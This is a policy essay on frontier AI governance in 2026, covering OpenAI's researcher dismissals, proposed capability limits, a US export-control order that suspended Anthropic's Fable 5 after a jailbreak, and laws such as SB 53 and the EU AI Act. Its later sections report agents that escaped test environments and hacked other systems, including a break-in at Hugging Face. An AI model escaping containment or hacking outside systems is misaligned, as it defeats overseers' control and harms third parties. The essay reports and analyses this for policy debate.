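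OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

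Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. OpenAI needs such rules because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers as well as competitors.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI should make its rules for talking to evaluators clear. If researchers think they could lose their jobs for speaking honestly with METR, they will say less, and METR's evaluations will become less useful. OpenAI could reduce this worry by letting someone independent review the investigation.

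### Could the companies agree to slow down together?

An agreement could address companies' reluctance to slow down alone. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors.

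On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far the most advanced AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

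OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08.

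Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

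The first objection is especially important for misuse. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can make a model much better at writing code and carrying out long tasks. If the extra training that turned GPT-5.6 Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber came after pretraining, a limit on pretraining loss would treat the two models as equally capable. A company that had reached the limit could also keep making its models better at hacking by spending more on later training.

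An agreement also has to change the values in the table. Each company needs to know whether the others are keeping to it, and a company that breaks it has to lose more than it gains. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

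Publishing loss figures, as both companies have now done, makes checking a little easier. But unless Moonshot and other developers also joined, they could catch up while the signatories waited. Competition authorities often object when rivals agree to hold back their products, which is another reason to involve governments.

### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

The US government had already shown in June that it could stop a release. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for agencies to check powerful AI models before launch. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had already spent thousands of hours together testing Fable's safeguards.

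Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control directive on June 12. The government ordered it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

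Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology to other countries, but under American rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its analysis *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

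According to Anthropic, the government cited its national security powers, but its letter gave no specific explanation. The company understood that the concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had also found them in its tests. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic thought that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

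If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. The government's best defence is that it could not be sure of this on June 12. A bypass discovered within days of a launch might be the first sign of a more serious weakness, and a short shutdown would be a reasonable precaution while experts looked for one.

But the order was poorly suited to this danger. It applied only to foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality. It also cut off foreign companies that were using Mythos to repair their software.

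On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline.

Before the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Anthropic made its product somewhat worse for honest users to prevent what it considered routine defensive work. Companies under government pressure may well do this again, because blocking the behaviour that worried officials is easier than persuading them it was harmless.

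Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that in return Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list is more detailed:

- Government testers get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
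- Anthropic quickly tells the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

These commitments are only weakly voluntary. According to Noqta (2026), a technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change." The second condition is so broad that Anthropic can't know what would trigger it.

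Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. If the government had already accepted such a scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same questions.

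### What the government asked of OpenAI

On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but gave access to only about 20 organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had requested a limited preview and OpenAI had shared the participants' names with the government.

Press accounts describe stronger government control. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they got access. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that Altman had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Since Altman reportedly said this, the government probably did more than receive a list of names. However, OpenAI faced a request rather than a legal order like the one Anthropic had received.

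The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. It was unclear how officials decided which customers were acceptable. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) noted that the restriction went beyond the voluntary reviews in Trump's June 2 order.

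OpenAI complied with the request but said such a process should not become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical and built safeguards for it, so without the request it presumably would have released the model more widely. It could have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. The restriction was temporary, and ordinary customers could use Sol by August.

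**In June 2026, an emergency order and an informal request did more to control releases than any law written for AI.** The officials behind them could reverse either decision without changing a rule. When OpenAI delayed Astra two months later, it told the White House in advance. A White House official described that notice to Axios as voluntary.

### What binds the companies now

The main outside controls differ in what they can reach:

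| Control | Misuse by customers | Release decisions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements | Help find weaknesses in safeguards | Advice, with no veto | To the government testers |
| California's SB 53 | Companies must follow their own rules on catastrophic risk | No power to block | Published safety rules and model reports, incident reports to the state |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the strongest models must reduce large-scale risks | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Documents and incident reports to regulators |
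| California's suit against OpenAI | Only as a precedent | Could require more care during tests | Evidence produced in court |
| US export controls | By limiting who gets access | Can stop access immediately | None in itself |

**Testing agreements.** Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let America's CAISI and Britain's AISI test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft's work with CAISI includes developing better methods for finding unexpected behaviour and ways people could misuse a model. With AISI, it will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations.

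Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said testing for national security risks requires expertise "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK." Government testers can find problems a company has missed, such as the jailbreak that led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguards. But the testing agreements depend on the companies' cooperation, and a company can release a model even if the testers are unhappy with it.

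**California's SB 53**, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose most of them. OpenAI may weaken its framework, including by raising its own thresholds, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

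The law also covers only a small part of misuse. It counts expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as a possible catastrophic risk, but it counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It therefore may not cover a cyberattack campaign in which a criminal directs the AI, and it does not cover ordinary scams.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law might not have helped even if Korbak's account is right.

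OpenAI wants Congress to build on such laws. Its June proposal for a federal framework would turn recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into national rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In the essay Mowshowitz discusses, Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

The European Commission gained much stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with about $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

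The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose a "systemic risk," which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that ignores a large misuse risk could therefore break the law even if it publishes excellent reports. But the law doesn't make the developer responsible for every customer who writes a phishing email.

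Developers who release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the models pose a systemic risk. The developer of a very capable open model offered in Europe therefore has most of the same duties as the developers of Claude or ChatGPT. These duties are much harder to enforce after release, because the Commission cannot recall downloaded copies. The law has the most effect on open models if developers comply before they publish the weights.

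The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue a research exemption excludes such tests from the law. If they are right, the Commission could control the sale of a dangerous model but not the tests in which it first caused harm.

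On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. To prove this, the state would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, that better ones would probably have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI should have expected something like it.

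The state has some useful evidence that the attack was foreseeable. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking abilities might get around the barriers and monitoring meant to contain it. Proving that the precautions were inadequate may be harder. OpenAI adopted much stricter controls after the attack, but American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them.

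No customer caused the break-in, so the suit doesn't directly concern misuse. A ruling on how much care a frontier developer owes outsiders could still influence later cases. Misuse cases would be harder to win, because the developer could blame the criminal who chose to cause the harm. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations should not protect them from such claims.

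### Should a government be able to stop a release?

The prisoner's dilemma is the best reason for outside control. In the example above, if releasing without good safeguards carried a penalty of more than one point, each company would do better to wait, whatever the other did. A government can impose such a penalty on every company, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement. It can also use secret intelligence about attackers, and it doesn't lose sales when a model is late.

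The developers accept much of this argument. Anthropic protested against the June order but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." OpenAI has urged policymakers to establish lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, and wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress." Amodei wants the law to require independent testing, give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

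Large companies can also benefit from regulation, because they can afford compliance staff that a new competitor can't. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models, as SB 53 and the EU law try to do.

The events of June support the main objections. Anthropic got no written technical reasons for the order. Officials reportedly chose OpenAI's first customers without publishing any criteria. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying, when the order ended, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," even though Trump's June 2 order had made pre-release reviews voluntary. A government with this much discretion could favour a company that supports it or punish one that criticises it, so its power needs limits whether or not it did either in June.

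Formal investigations and lawsuits are slow. The Commission was still preparing to open its investigations about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and California took about four months to sue. In that time OpenAI released two new generations of its leading model. Courts and regulators can punish past carelessness and influence later releases, but they will rarely act fast enough to stop a particular one.

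A national order also leaves foreign open models available. While Fable was offline, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7, which could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. This objection to national orders would be much weaker if a company were about to release a model far ahead of the others, because that model would have no close substitutes.

I think governments should have the power to delay a release, but with conditions that were missing in June. Officials with evidence of serious danger could impose an immediate pause of perhaps two weeks. To extend it, they would have to give the company their technical reasons and persuade a court or an independent panel, which would apply the same standard to every developer. Officials could publish the general reason and keep sensitive details secret. Two weeks would have been long enough in June for Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI to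 compare Fable with other models.

The power to stop a model would mainly help with catastrophic misuse, because a government can't sensibly stop a model every time someone might use it for fraud. For protection against everyday scams, fake images and stolen accounts, customers and victims would still depend largely on the companies' safeguards and on ordinary laws against people who misuse the models.
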